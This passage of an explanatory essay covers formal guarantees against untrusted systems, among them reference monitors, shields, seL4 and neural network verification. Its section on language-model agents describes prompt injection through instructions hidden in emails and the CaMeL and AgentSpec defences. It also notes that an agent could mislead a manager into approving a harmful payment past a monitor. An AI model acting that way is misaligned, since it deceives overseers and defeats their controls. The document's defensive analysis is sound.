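|---|---|---|
| ATTACK | QHZMBX | QASMDH |
| DEFEND | NWNIQE | QASMDH |

All 308,915,776 six-letter pads were equally likely, so the opponent has no reason to prefer one row to the other. More computing power doesn't help him, because trying every pad gives him every six-letter string exactly once.

Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. For a message of *n* letters there are 26ⁿ equally likely pads, and exactly one of them turns any given message *m* into any given encrypted text *c*. So P(*c* | *m*) = 1/26ⁿ for every *m*, and P(*c*) is therefore also 1/26ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem:

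P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × P(*c* | *m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*)

An eavesdropper who was 70 per cent sure of an attack before he intercepted the text is still 70 per cent sure afterwards.

The proof requires a random pad that stays secret. If the sender uses the same pad twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. The proof covers only secrecy. An enemy who already knows that QASMDH means ATTACK can subtract ATTACK from QASMDH to find the pad, then use it to encrypt DEFEND and send that instead.

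Pads are inconvenient because people have to deliver a secret pad as long as all the text they will ever send. Ordinary encryption uses a short key, perhaps 256 binary digits, for messages of any length. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key, and for a long message usually only the right one would produce readable text. Ordinary encryption is therefore secure only if the eavesdropper has too little time to try every key and no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. For a scheme that works with keys of any length, such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes this as the question of whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them.

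AI systems cast doubt on two assumptions of this kind in late 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation followed within a month. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems are hard (Enter.co, *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*). The new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

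In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the problems behind two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These standards use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and are meant to resist quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, the algorithm needs far more computation than existing attacks at the key sizes in use and outperforms them only at much larger sizes. The group still expected improvements soon, and Anthropic said its long-term confidence in this type of lattice had fallen, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported.

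The standards survived, but the episode shows how this kind of security differs from a one-time pad's. Experts trust the standards because many capable people have failed to break them, but a cleverer attacker might succeed. No discovery about algorithms could weaken the pad, because Shannon's proof doesn't assume that anything is hard to compute.

### Checking answers instead of predicting them

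People often need an answer from a computer they don't trust. Checking the answer can be easy even when it's impossible to predict whether the computer will make a mistake. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised an easy way to check the result of a matrix multiplication.

Suppose the computer claims that the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. Multiplying them again by the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about 3*n*²:

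1. Toss a coin for each of *n* places to make a column *r* of 0s and 1s.
2. Compute *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*.
3. Accept *C* if *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, and otherwise reject it.

A correct *C* always passes. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns a *C* whose last entry is 51. If the coins give *r* = (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93) while *Cr* = (41, 94), and the test rejects the answer. If they give (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the test accepts it. The test catches this error exactly when the second coin gives 1, which is half the time.

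The check catches any other error at least as often. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row and column *j*. That row of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever the other coins show, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero. A wrong answer therefore passes one round with probability at most ½. If each round uses fresh coins, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

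This bound holds whether the computer is faulty or malicious, and however intelligent it is. The checker doesn't need to predict the computer, but the computer must be unable to predict the coins. If a malicious computer knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them.

In an *interactive proof*, the checker also asks questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Suppose a powerful machine claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. A person can test this claim even if she can't compare large networks.

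1. She secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, and shuffles its dots at random.
2. She shows the machine the shuffled network and asks which one she started from.
3. If the networks really are different, a powerful enough machine can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue to the coin, so even an infinitely powerful machine is right only half the time.

If a machine's claim is false, it has less than a one in a million chance of giving 20 correct answers. Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by several others, that this approach covers every problem a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A person could become almost certain of the answer without learning the winning strategy. The machine would still have to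 find the answer, which might take far too long on a large board.

For software, the equivalent is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. The person who wants to run a program states a rule, such as "write only to the 100 memory cells numbered 0 to 99". The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys. Suppose the program starts with *i* = 0 and, as long as *i* < 100, writes to cell *i* and adds 1 to *i*. The supplier proposes the invariant "*i* is at least 0". The user's computer works out from the program's text what this invariant must satisfy:

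- 0 is at least 0.
- If *i* is at least 0 and less than 100, then cell *i* is one of the permitted cells.
- If *i* is at least 0 and less than 100, then *i* + 1 is at least 0.

Once a small checker confirms the supplier's proofs of these statements, the program can run without supervision. Changing 100 to 101 in the program would make the second statement false, because *i* could then be 100, so no valid proof of it would exist. If a change leaves the proof valid, the new version still obeys the rule.

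Finding the proof used to take the most work. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) writes that verified software is rare because it takes expert work, and tests whether language models can do that work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with up to 50 attempts at each task, produced code and a machine-checked proof for 95.0 per cent of 423 specifications. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the result doesn't show that models can decide what a program should do.

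### AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians use proof checkers too, the most popular being Lean, and in 2026 these checkers were given a large number of proofs written by AI. As Yao explains, proof assistants like Lean have a small kernel that checks every step mechanically. A mistake in the programs that search for proofs can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel, however complicated or unreliable those programs are.

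In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's statement that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

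OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but worried about those with no Lean proof. For those results, readers must either follow the argument themselves or judge how reliable the model usually is.

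A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. For example, the claim "every number greater than 2 that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes" is trivial to prove in Lean, because no number is both even and odd. Anyone who mistook this claim for Goldbach's conjecture would think a famous problem had been solved. So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

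Real cases have been less serious. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a similar mismatch. Its Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. In both cases the kernel has checked only the Lean version, so readers have to check the rest of the paper themselves.

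### Physical law and uncomputable functions

Fox thinks it is almost certain that no machine, whatever its design, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. He notes that people have often been wrong when they declared that no machine would ever do something, such as beat a top Go player.

His argument for the second limit starts from the premise that, as far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can. This claim, the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, depends on current physics being right about what exists, so it is not a theorem.

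If the thesis is true, a superintelligence can't solve the halting problem either. But this limits a superintelligence that guards a system as much as one that attacks it, and it is hard to think of a catastrophe that requires solving the halting problem.

Physical law rules out some attacks. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A machine that tried all 2²⁵⁶ keys of a modern cipher and erased one bit for each would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than the Sun gives out in 10²² years. This calculation doesn't cover a machine that avoids erasing information, or one that finds the key without trying them all.

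Physical limits are the most general guarantees available, but they rule out very little of what people fear from AI. Criminals already steal money and write computer viruses, governments already manipulate public opinion, and nature has produced lethal epidemics without any intelligence. No law of physics prevents a machine from doing these things too. Even the speed of light barely constrains a machine on Earth, since a signal can reach the other side of the world in less than a tenth of a second.

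### Moves outside the rules

The stronger guarantees exclude more, but each covers only one precisely defined event, such as losing a game, revealing a message or writing to a forbidden memory cell. A program that writes only to its permitted cells could still fill them with false figures. Like the evenness proof, each guarantee also assumes that the opponent can make only the moves its model allows. That assumption fails if a Nim player puts a counter back on a heap or a spy photographs the pad.

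Experience with encryption suggests that capable opponents look for ways around a proof. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and instead attack its implementation. A stronger proof may therefore send attackers elsewhere. For example, a one-time pad would keep a general's orders secret even from a superintelligence, but the superintelligence could still try to talk him into giving different orders. The proof is still useful because it leaves defenders fewer routes to watch, but how much protection it gives depends on how easy the other routes are.

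## Limits enforced on what a system can do

The rules of Nim already limit what the players can do. A computer program or a robot usually has far more moves available, and some of them are harmful. Engineers can block those moves by putting a simple component between the unpredictable system and the world, as a bank does when it refuses to let a trading program overdraw its account. If every action must pass through the component, a proof about the component is enough to establish the limits, and nobody has to predict or understand the system behind it.

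### What a monitor can enforce

A *monitor* checks each step of a running program and stops the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and much of the security software in operating systems work this way. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which keeps a program from passing on what the file contains. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

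Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, the constraints whose violation happens at a definite moment. The argument has three steps:

1. A monitor observes only the run in progress. The rule must therefore judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have made.
2. A run can end at any time, so a monitor can't let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
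3. A monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps.

"Customers who pay get the service" is not a safety property. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken the money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may do nothing. Secrecy is not a safety property either, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run.

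Schneider also found safety properties that no monitor can enforce. For example, the rule "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. A monitor can enforce the rule if it limits the program's steps instead of seconds, because stopping the program also stops the count.

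Later researchers gave monitors more power by letting them hold back a program's actions and release them afterwards. An escrow agent does this with money, keeping the payment until the goods arrive so that no seller gets paid without delivering. A monitor that could only stop the program would have to stop it whenever it tried to pay before delivery, even if the goods would have arrived later.

The result holds only if the monitor can stop the program, the program cannot alter the monitor, and every relevant action reaches the monitor. For the file rule, somebody has to identify every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system.

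### Enforcing "never" without certifying it

No method can certify every program that will never do some forbidden thing, but a monitor can still stop programs from doing it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) illustrates this with a program that must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor has the much easier task of checking, at each step, whether the next instruction writes to one of those cells, and stopping the program if it does.

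The same method works for the program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If a monitor blocks the instruction to open the safe, the safe stays closed whether the conjecture is true or false. The guarantee applies only to the program and monitor together.

Checking a program before it runs still has advantages where possible. The program runs at full speed, and no monitor interrupts it partway through. A monitor might stop a payroll program after it has paid half the staff, and somebody would then have to undo those payments or make the rest by hand.

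Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's account of what monitors can do. A monitor enforces a rule only if its own intervention obeys the rule, so a monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce "the program never stops". This matters for a pacemaker, which harms the patient if it stops. The intervention must also come in time. Suppose a program declares that it has finished with a printer, and the system then lends the printer to someone else. If the system can't then block the first program's access, a monitor can detect a false declaration only when both are already using the printer.

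They also showed that changing a program before it runs can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence is secret, and programs must behave exactly as they would if it weren't there. A monitor can't tell whether a program's behaviour depends on the file. But an engineer can rewrite every program so that any listing of the folder leaves the file out, without working out which programs depend on it. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others now behave as if it weren't there.

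### A fallback controller

Stopping a program is often harmless, but cutting off an aircraft's controls is not. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the *Simplex architecture* for such systems in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well, but that nobody has verified;
- a simple controller that engineers can prove safe from a certain set of states;
- a switch that hands over to the simple controller before the system can leave that set.

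The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller may be a neural network or contain many mistakes. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose designers backed up its advanced flight controls with a simpler set based on those of the older 747.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on proofs about machines controlled by software, uses a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car is at distance *d* from the obstacle and moving at speed *v*. It can brake at *b* and accelerate at up to *A*, and its controller makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds. The fallback is full braking. An arbitrary driver may accelerate only if

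*d* ≥ *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

The formula covers the worst case, in which the car accelerates fully for the *ε* seconds before the next decision. In that time it travels *εv* + *Aε*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *Aε*. It then needs a distance of (*v* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the right-hand side.

Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with *b* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and *ε* = 0.5 s. After half a second of full acceleration, it has covered 10.25 m and is moving at 21 m/s. It needs another 44.1 m to stop, so the threshold is 54.35 m.

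The proof uses the invariant "the car can still stop in time", or *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

1. The invariant is true at the start, by assumption.
2. Suppose the car brakes. Each metre it travels reduces *d* by a metre, and it also reduces the stopping distance *v*²/2*b* by a metre. The difference between them stays the same, so the invariant stays true until the car stops.
3. Suppose the car accelerates. The test has just shown that it could accelerate fully for *ε* seconds and still stop in time. Accelerating less, or for a shorter time, leaves more room, so the invariant is true at every moment up to the next decision.
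4. Since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, *d* is never negative either, and the car never passes the obstacle.

As with the counter that stays even, the proof doesn't depend on how the driver chooses, so the driver can be a reckless person or a neural network. The rule may require the car to brake only briefly. At 54 m from the obstacle and 20 m/s, the test fails and the car must brake. Half a second later, the car is 44.6 m away and moving at 17.5 m/s. The threshold at that speed is 43.2 m, so the driver may accelerate again.

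The fallback has to work as well as the proof assumes. Suppose the car accelerates for half a second from exactly 54.35 m and then brakes, but a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². It will hit the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. An engineer can allow for this by using a lower value of *b*, but the car will then brake earlier on dry roads too.

### Shields for systems that learn

A person had to find the formula for Platzer's rule, but Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such rules automatically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to prefer those that earn more reward. It may do something dangerous while it is learning, and nothing guarantees that what it finally learns is safe. A *shield* blocks dangerous actions both during and after learning. It can give the learner a list of safe actions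 to choose from, or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the system and its environment, which the environment wins if it ever forces a violation. The computer finds every state from which the environment could force one, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to such a state. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

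A water tank shows what the result looks like. Suppose the level must stay between 1 and 20 litres. Users draw up to 2 litres a minute, and an open valve adds 3. Whenever the learner opens or closes the valve, it must stay that way for at least three minutes. After that, the learner decides every minute whether to switch it again. The shield consists of four conditions:

| Valve now | Learner's choice | Allowed if the level is |
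|---|---|---|
| Closed | Keep it closed for another minute | at least 3 litres |
| Closed | Open it | at most 11 litres |
| Open | Keep it open for another minute | at most 17 litres |
| Open | Close it | at least 7 litres |

For example, users could draw 6 litres in the three minutes after the valve closes, so closing it is safe only if the tank holds at least 7. A monitor that checked only one minute ahead would allow the learner to close the valve at 3 litres, and the tank could then run dry before the valve was allowed to reopen. The table allows at least one choice at every level from 1 to 20 litres, so the shield always has a safe action available. It also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks only choices that could lead to a violation.

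The calculation requires a model of the environment, though not an exact one. The tank model assumes only that people won't use more than 2 litres of water a minute. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment can do. If someone fits a larger tap, the guarantee no longer holds.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, considers this the main weakness of shields and similar methods. He writes that they need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need to know how the system moves, or don't scale to large problems. These requirements are hardest to meet in open-ended settings, where people most need guarantees. In one of his examples, a warehouse delivery robot discovers a shortcut that its model classifies as safe, because the robot has never been there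 when forklifts were passing. He proposes that such robots keep measuring how reliable their models are and treat unfamiliar routes as uncertified. This would give the robot a reason to avoid the shortcut, but he presents the proposal as a research programme, not a finished method.

### Barrier functions

The shield for the tank blocks a choice completely or not at all. Control engineers often prefer a limit that tightens gradually, and they use *control barrier functions* to get one. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The system is safe if it never leaves the set where *h* ≥ 0. In a common version, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, a filter allows only control actions for which

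d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the main controller requests an action that breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

The condition lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The product *h*(*t*)e^(*αt*) has derivative e^(*αt*)(d*h*/d*t* + *αh*), which is never negative, so the product never falls below its starting value, *h*(0). Therefore *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), so if the system starts safe, *h* never becomes negative and the system stays safe.

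For the car, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the room left over after an emergency stop. The condition then limits the car's acceleration to *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1). With *α* = 1 per second, and the same car at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Room left, *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | no limit beyond the car's own 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
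| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter works only if the machine can always carry out some action that satisfies the condition. If an engineer overestimated the brakes and used *b* = 6, the filter would sometimes require braking of 6 m/s² from a car capable of only 5. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this conflict between safety conditions and what motors and brakes can deliver. For systems described by linear equations, they provide certificates that an action satisfying the condition will always be available within a given region of states.

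*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that gusts of wind and errors in the model can still push a system out of the safe set. The condition then helps it return, because when *h* is negative, −*αh* is positive and *h* has to rise. This is useful for an aircraft that has strayed from its corridor, but not for a car that has hit a wall. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) give a stronger guarantee that the system will respect its limits as long as disturbances stay below a known bound. They also train a faster approximation of their filter for machines with little computing time, but the proof applies only to the exact version.

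Filters can also make a machine worse at its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines controllers that, without a filter, would reach their target from any starting point. With a filter added, the machine may come to rest in the wrong place, travel in a loop or move away without limit. For example, a robot on its way to a charger behind a pillar might stop safely in front of the pillar and never reach the charger.

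All these methods also depend on accurate measurements. If a camera system reports that an obstacle is 60 m away when it is really 50 m away, Platzer's rule lets a car at 20 m/s accelerate. Half a second later, the car will need 44.1 m to stop but will be only 39.75 m from the obstacle. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this problem, a lack of "ground truth," among the main limits of monitoring. It adds that cameras and neural networks inside a controller are hard to verify.

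### A verified kernel

Schneider's conditions require that a program can't alter its monitor or take actions the monitor can't detect. On most computers, the operating system's *kernel*, which has full control of the machine, enforces this. It controls which memory each program may use and which other programs it may contact. A mistake in the kernel can undo every other protection, and the kernels of common operating systems contain millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct.

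The seL4 kernel is small enough to verify. Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues in Australia completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. A computer checked every step. The work took about 20 person-years, about 11 of them on the proof itself and the rest on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Verification revealed 144 defects in the code, after testing and use had revealed 16.

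The proof shows that the C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes outside its own memory because of a programming error, whatever the programs running on it do. The proof doesn't show that the specification is what people wanted, so the team also proved that a kernel that meets the specification lets no program change data without permission. They later proved a similar result about reading data. Another proof showed that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

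These proofs don't show that the programs running on seL4 are correct. A faulty navigation program will still give wrong directions, though it can't overwrite the program that controls the engine. The proofs assume that the hardware works and that the permissions are set up correctly.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The programme's professional attackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the critical software with methods that allow proofs, and the attackers failed to break in, even with six weeks and full access to the source code. A later trial used Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on one of its computers. The attackers started with full control of the compartment of that computer that ran the camera's unverified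 software. They could not get out of the compartment or interfere with the flight.

The second trial shows the value of limiting what a component can do instead of trusting it. The engineers didn't have to verify the camera software, because the helicopter was safe to fly even when an attacker controlled that software. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but the trials tested the whole vehicle, including parts that no proof covered.

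### The eBPF verifier

Monitors and kernels check a program while it runs, but the eBPF verifier checks small extension programs for the Linux kernel before approving them to run. These programs might count network traffic or block certain connections. They run inside the kernel, so a mistake in one could crash the whole machine.

The verifier works through the paths a program could take and tracks the range of values each number might have. It rejects the program if any path might read or write memory outside the permitted area, if it can't establish that every path ends, or if the analysis exceeds one million instructions.

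This method over-approximates what a program can do, so the verifier rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a program may use eight memory cells, numbered 0 to 7. It reads a number *x* between 0 and 7, calculates *y* = 7 − *x*, and writes to cell *x* + *y*. That is always cell 7, so the program is safe. But a verifier that tracks the ranges of *x* and *y* separately finds only that each lies between 0 and 7. It rejects the program because their sum could then be as high as 14. The programmer can fix this by adding an instruction before the write that stops the program if the sum exceeds 7. The sum never does, so the program behaves as before, but the verifier can now establish that the write stays within the eight cells.

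Programmers complain about such rejections, but they are a minor problem, because most eBPF programs are short and their authors can rewrite them. A larger problem is that the verifier is itself a complicated program and, unlike seL4, has no proof that all of it is correct. It is meant to be sound, but Linux developers have had to fix errors that made it accept unsafe programs.

### Limits on language-model agents

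A language model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software carries out actions that the text specifies, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. Since every action goes through that software, a monitor there can check each one against formal rules before the software carries it out, regardless of how the model produced the text.

AgentSpec, which researchers at Singapore Management University presented in 2025, is a language for writing such rules. Each rule states which event triggers it, which conditions to check and what to do if they hold, such as blocking the action or asking the user. In their tests, the rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that write code. Presumably no rule described the rest. VeriGuard, also from 2025, has a language model write the rules as a program, then verifies it against a formal specification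 before the agent starts work.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, deals with agents that read text from strangers. An email might contain instructions addressed to the agent, and a model may follow them as if they came from its user. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing the outside text. A separate model, which can't take actions, extracts information from that text. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks this record against a set of rules before every action. For example, a rule might allow a document to be sent only to people who already have access to it.

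CaMeL's rules concern the flow of information. Schneider showed that no monitor can control this flow exactly, but he noted that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy and is a safety property. The stricter rule also blocks some harmless actions. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

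Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in *Containment Verification* that a verified layer between a model and its tools can make every action comply with a stated policy, whatever the model outputs. The proof assumes that the model can affect the world only through that layer.

How much such a limit reduces a system's usefulness depends on the task. An assistant that answers questions about one folder of documents needs permission to read that folder and nothing else, so a strict rule hardly affects its users. People also want agents that can install software, negotiate with suppliers and deal with unforeseen problems, and these agents need a wide range of permissions. The more permissions an agent has, the fewer kinds of harm its monitor can rule out.

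### Harm through permitted actions

Even a strict set of permissions may allow harm, though sometimes a better rule can prevent it. A program limited to £100 per payment could still spend £10,000 in a hundred payments, but the monitor can also keep a running total and enforce a daily limit. This rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of the problem, because the harm can be measured by adding up the payments.

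Rules about files, payments and network connections don't prevent bad advice. A medical assistant that has no tools and can only answer patients' questions could still tell a patient to ignore the symptoms of a heart attack. A monitor could compare any dose it mentions with a table of maximum doses and block the answer if the dose is too high, but this would prevent only one kind of mistake. There is no formal test for whether an answer is good advice, because that depends on the patient's condition and on what the patient does after reading it. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee.

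The same difficulty affects rules that require a person's approval. A monitor can guarantee that no large payment goes out until a manager approves it. But if the manager relies on the agent to explain what the payment is for, the agent can mislead the manager into approving a bad one, and the monitor will let it through.

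## Proofs about trained neural networks

No monitor can stop a medical assistant from giving bad advice, because there is no formal test for bad advice. The alternative is to prove something about the neural network that produces the answers. Training, rather than a programmer, set the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what it computes, by adjusting them until its outputs fitted a set of examples. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the network is a mathematical function that anyone with a copy can write down in full. As with the logistic map, the rule is fully known, but its consequences are hard to work out.

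For any network *f*, the verification question is whether *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y* of acceptable outputs for every input *x* in a region *X*. For a network that classifies pictures, *X* might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by a barely visible amount, and *Y* every output that ranks "stop sign" first. Such slight changes fool many networks. Testing can't rule out such errors, because even a small picture with 3,072 colour values has more than 10^1,465 variants if each value can stay the same or move one step up or down.

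### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to cover a whole region is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with 0. This last step is the *ReLU* function, max(0, *z*). Take a layer with one input, two neurons and one output:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
- *y* = 1 − 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

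Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that *y* never falls below −2.

1. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. Since −*x* is also between −1 and 1, so is *h*₂ between 0 and 1.
3. So *y* is at most 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 and at least 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

This bound is sound but too loose for the proof. For *y* to reach −3, both neurons would have to equal 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation does not account for the neurons' shared input. In fact *h*₁ + *h*₂ = |*x*|, so *y* = 1 − 2|*x*|, which never falls below −1.

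Splitting the region in two fixes this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* is between −1 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* has the same range. The two cases cover every input, so *y* is never below −1.

If *y* passes through a second layer of the same kind, then a third, and so on, the true range stays the same at every depth. But the error in the interval bound grows, because each layer's bound starts from the previous layer's overestimate.

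| Layers | True range | Interval bound | Cases needed for the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −3 to 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −7 to 1 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | −15 to 1 | 8 |
| 10 | −1 to 1 | −2,047 to 1 | 1,024 |

With 50 layers, splitting would need about 10¹⁵ cases. A better method bounds each neuron by a sloping line instead of a constant. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x*, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 1 and *y* is at least −1, without any splitting. The same step works for every later layer, so 50 layers need only 50 short steps.

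Sloping lines do not always give tight enough bounds, so most leading verifiers combine them with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*. They bound the whole region, split it if the bound is too loose, discard each part for which the proof succeeds, and split the rest again.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Early verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified much larger networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft computers. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It receives the distance, direction, heading and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces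 of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Each ReLU neuron is either on (its total input is positive) or off, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the problem consists of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex algorithm solves. Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by letting a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairing them as it searches. It splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

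They tried ten properties, of which these are some:

| Property | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
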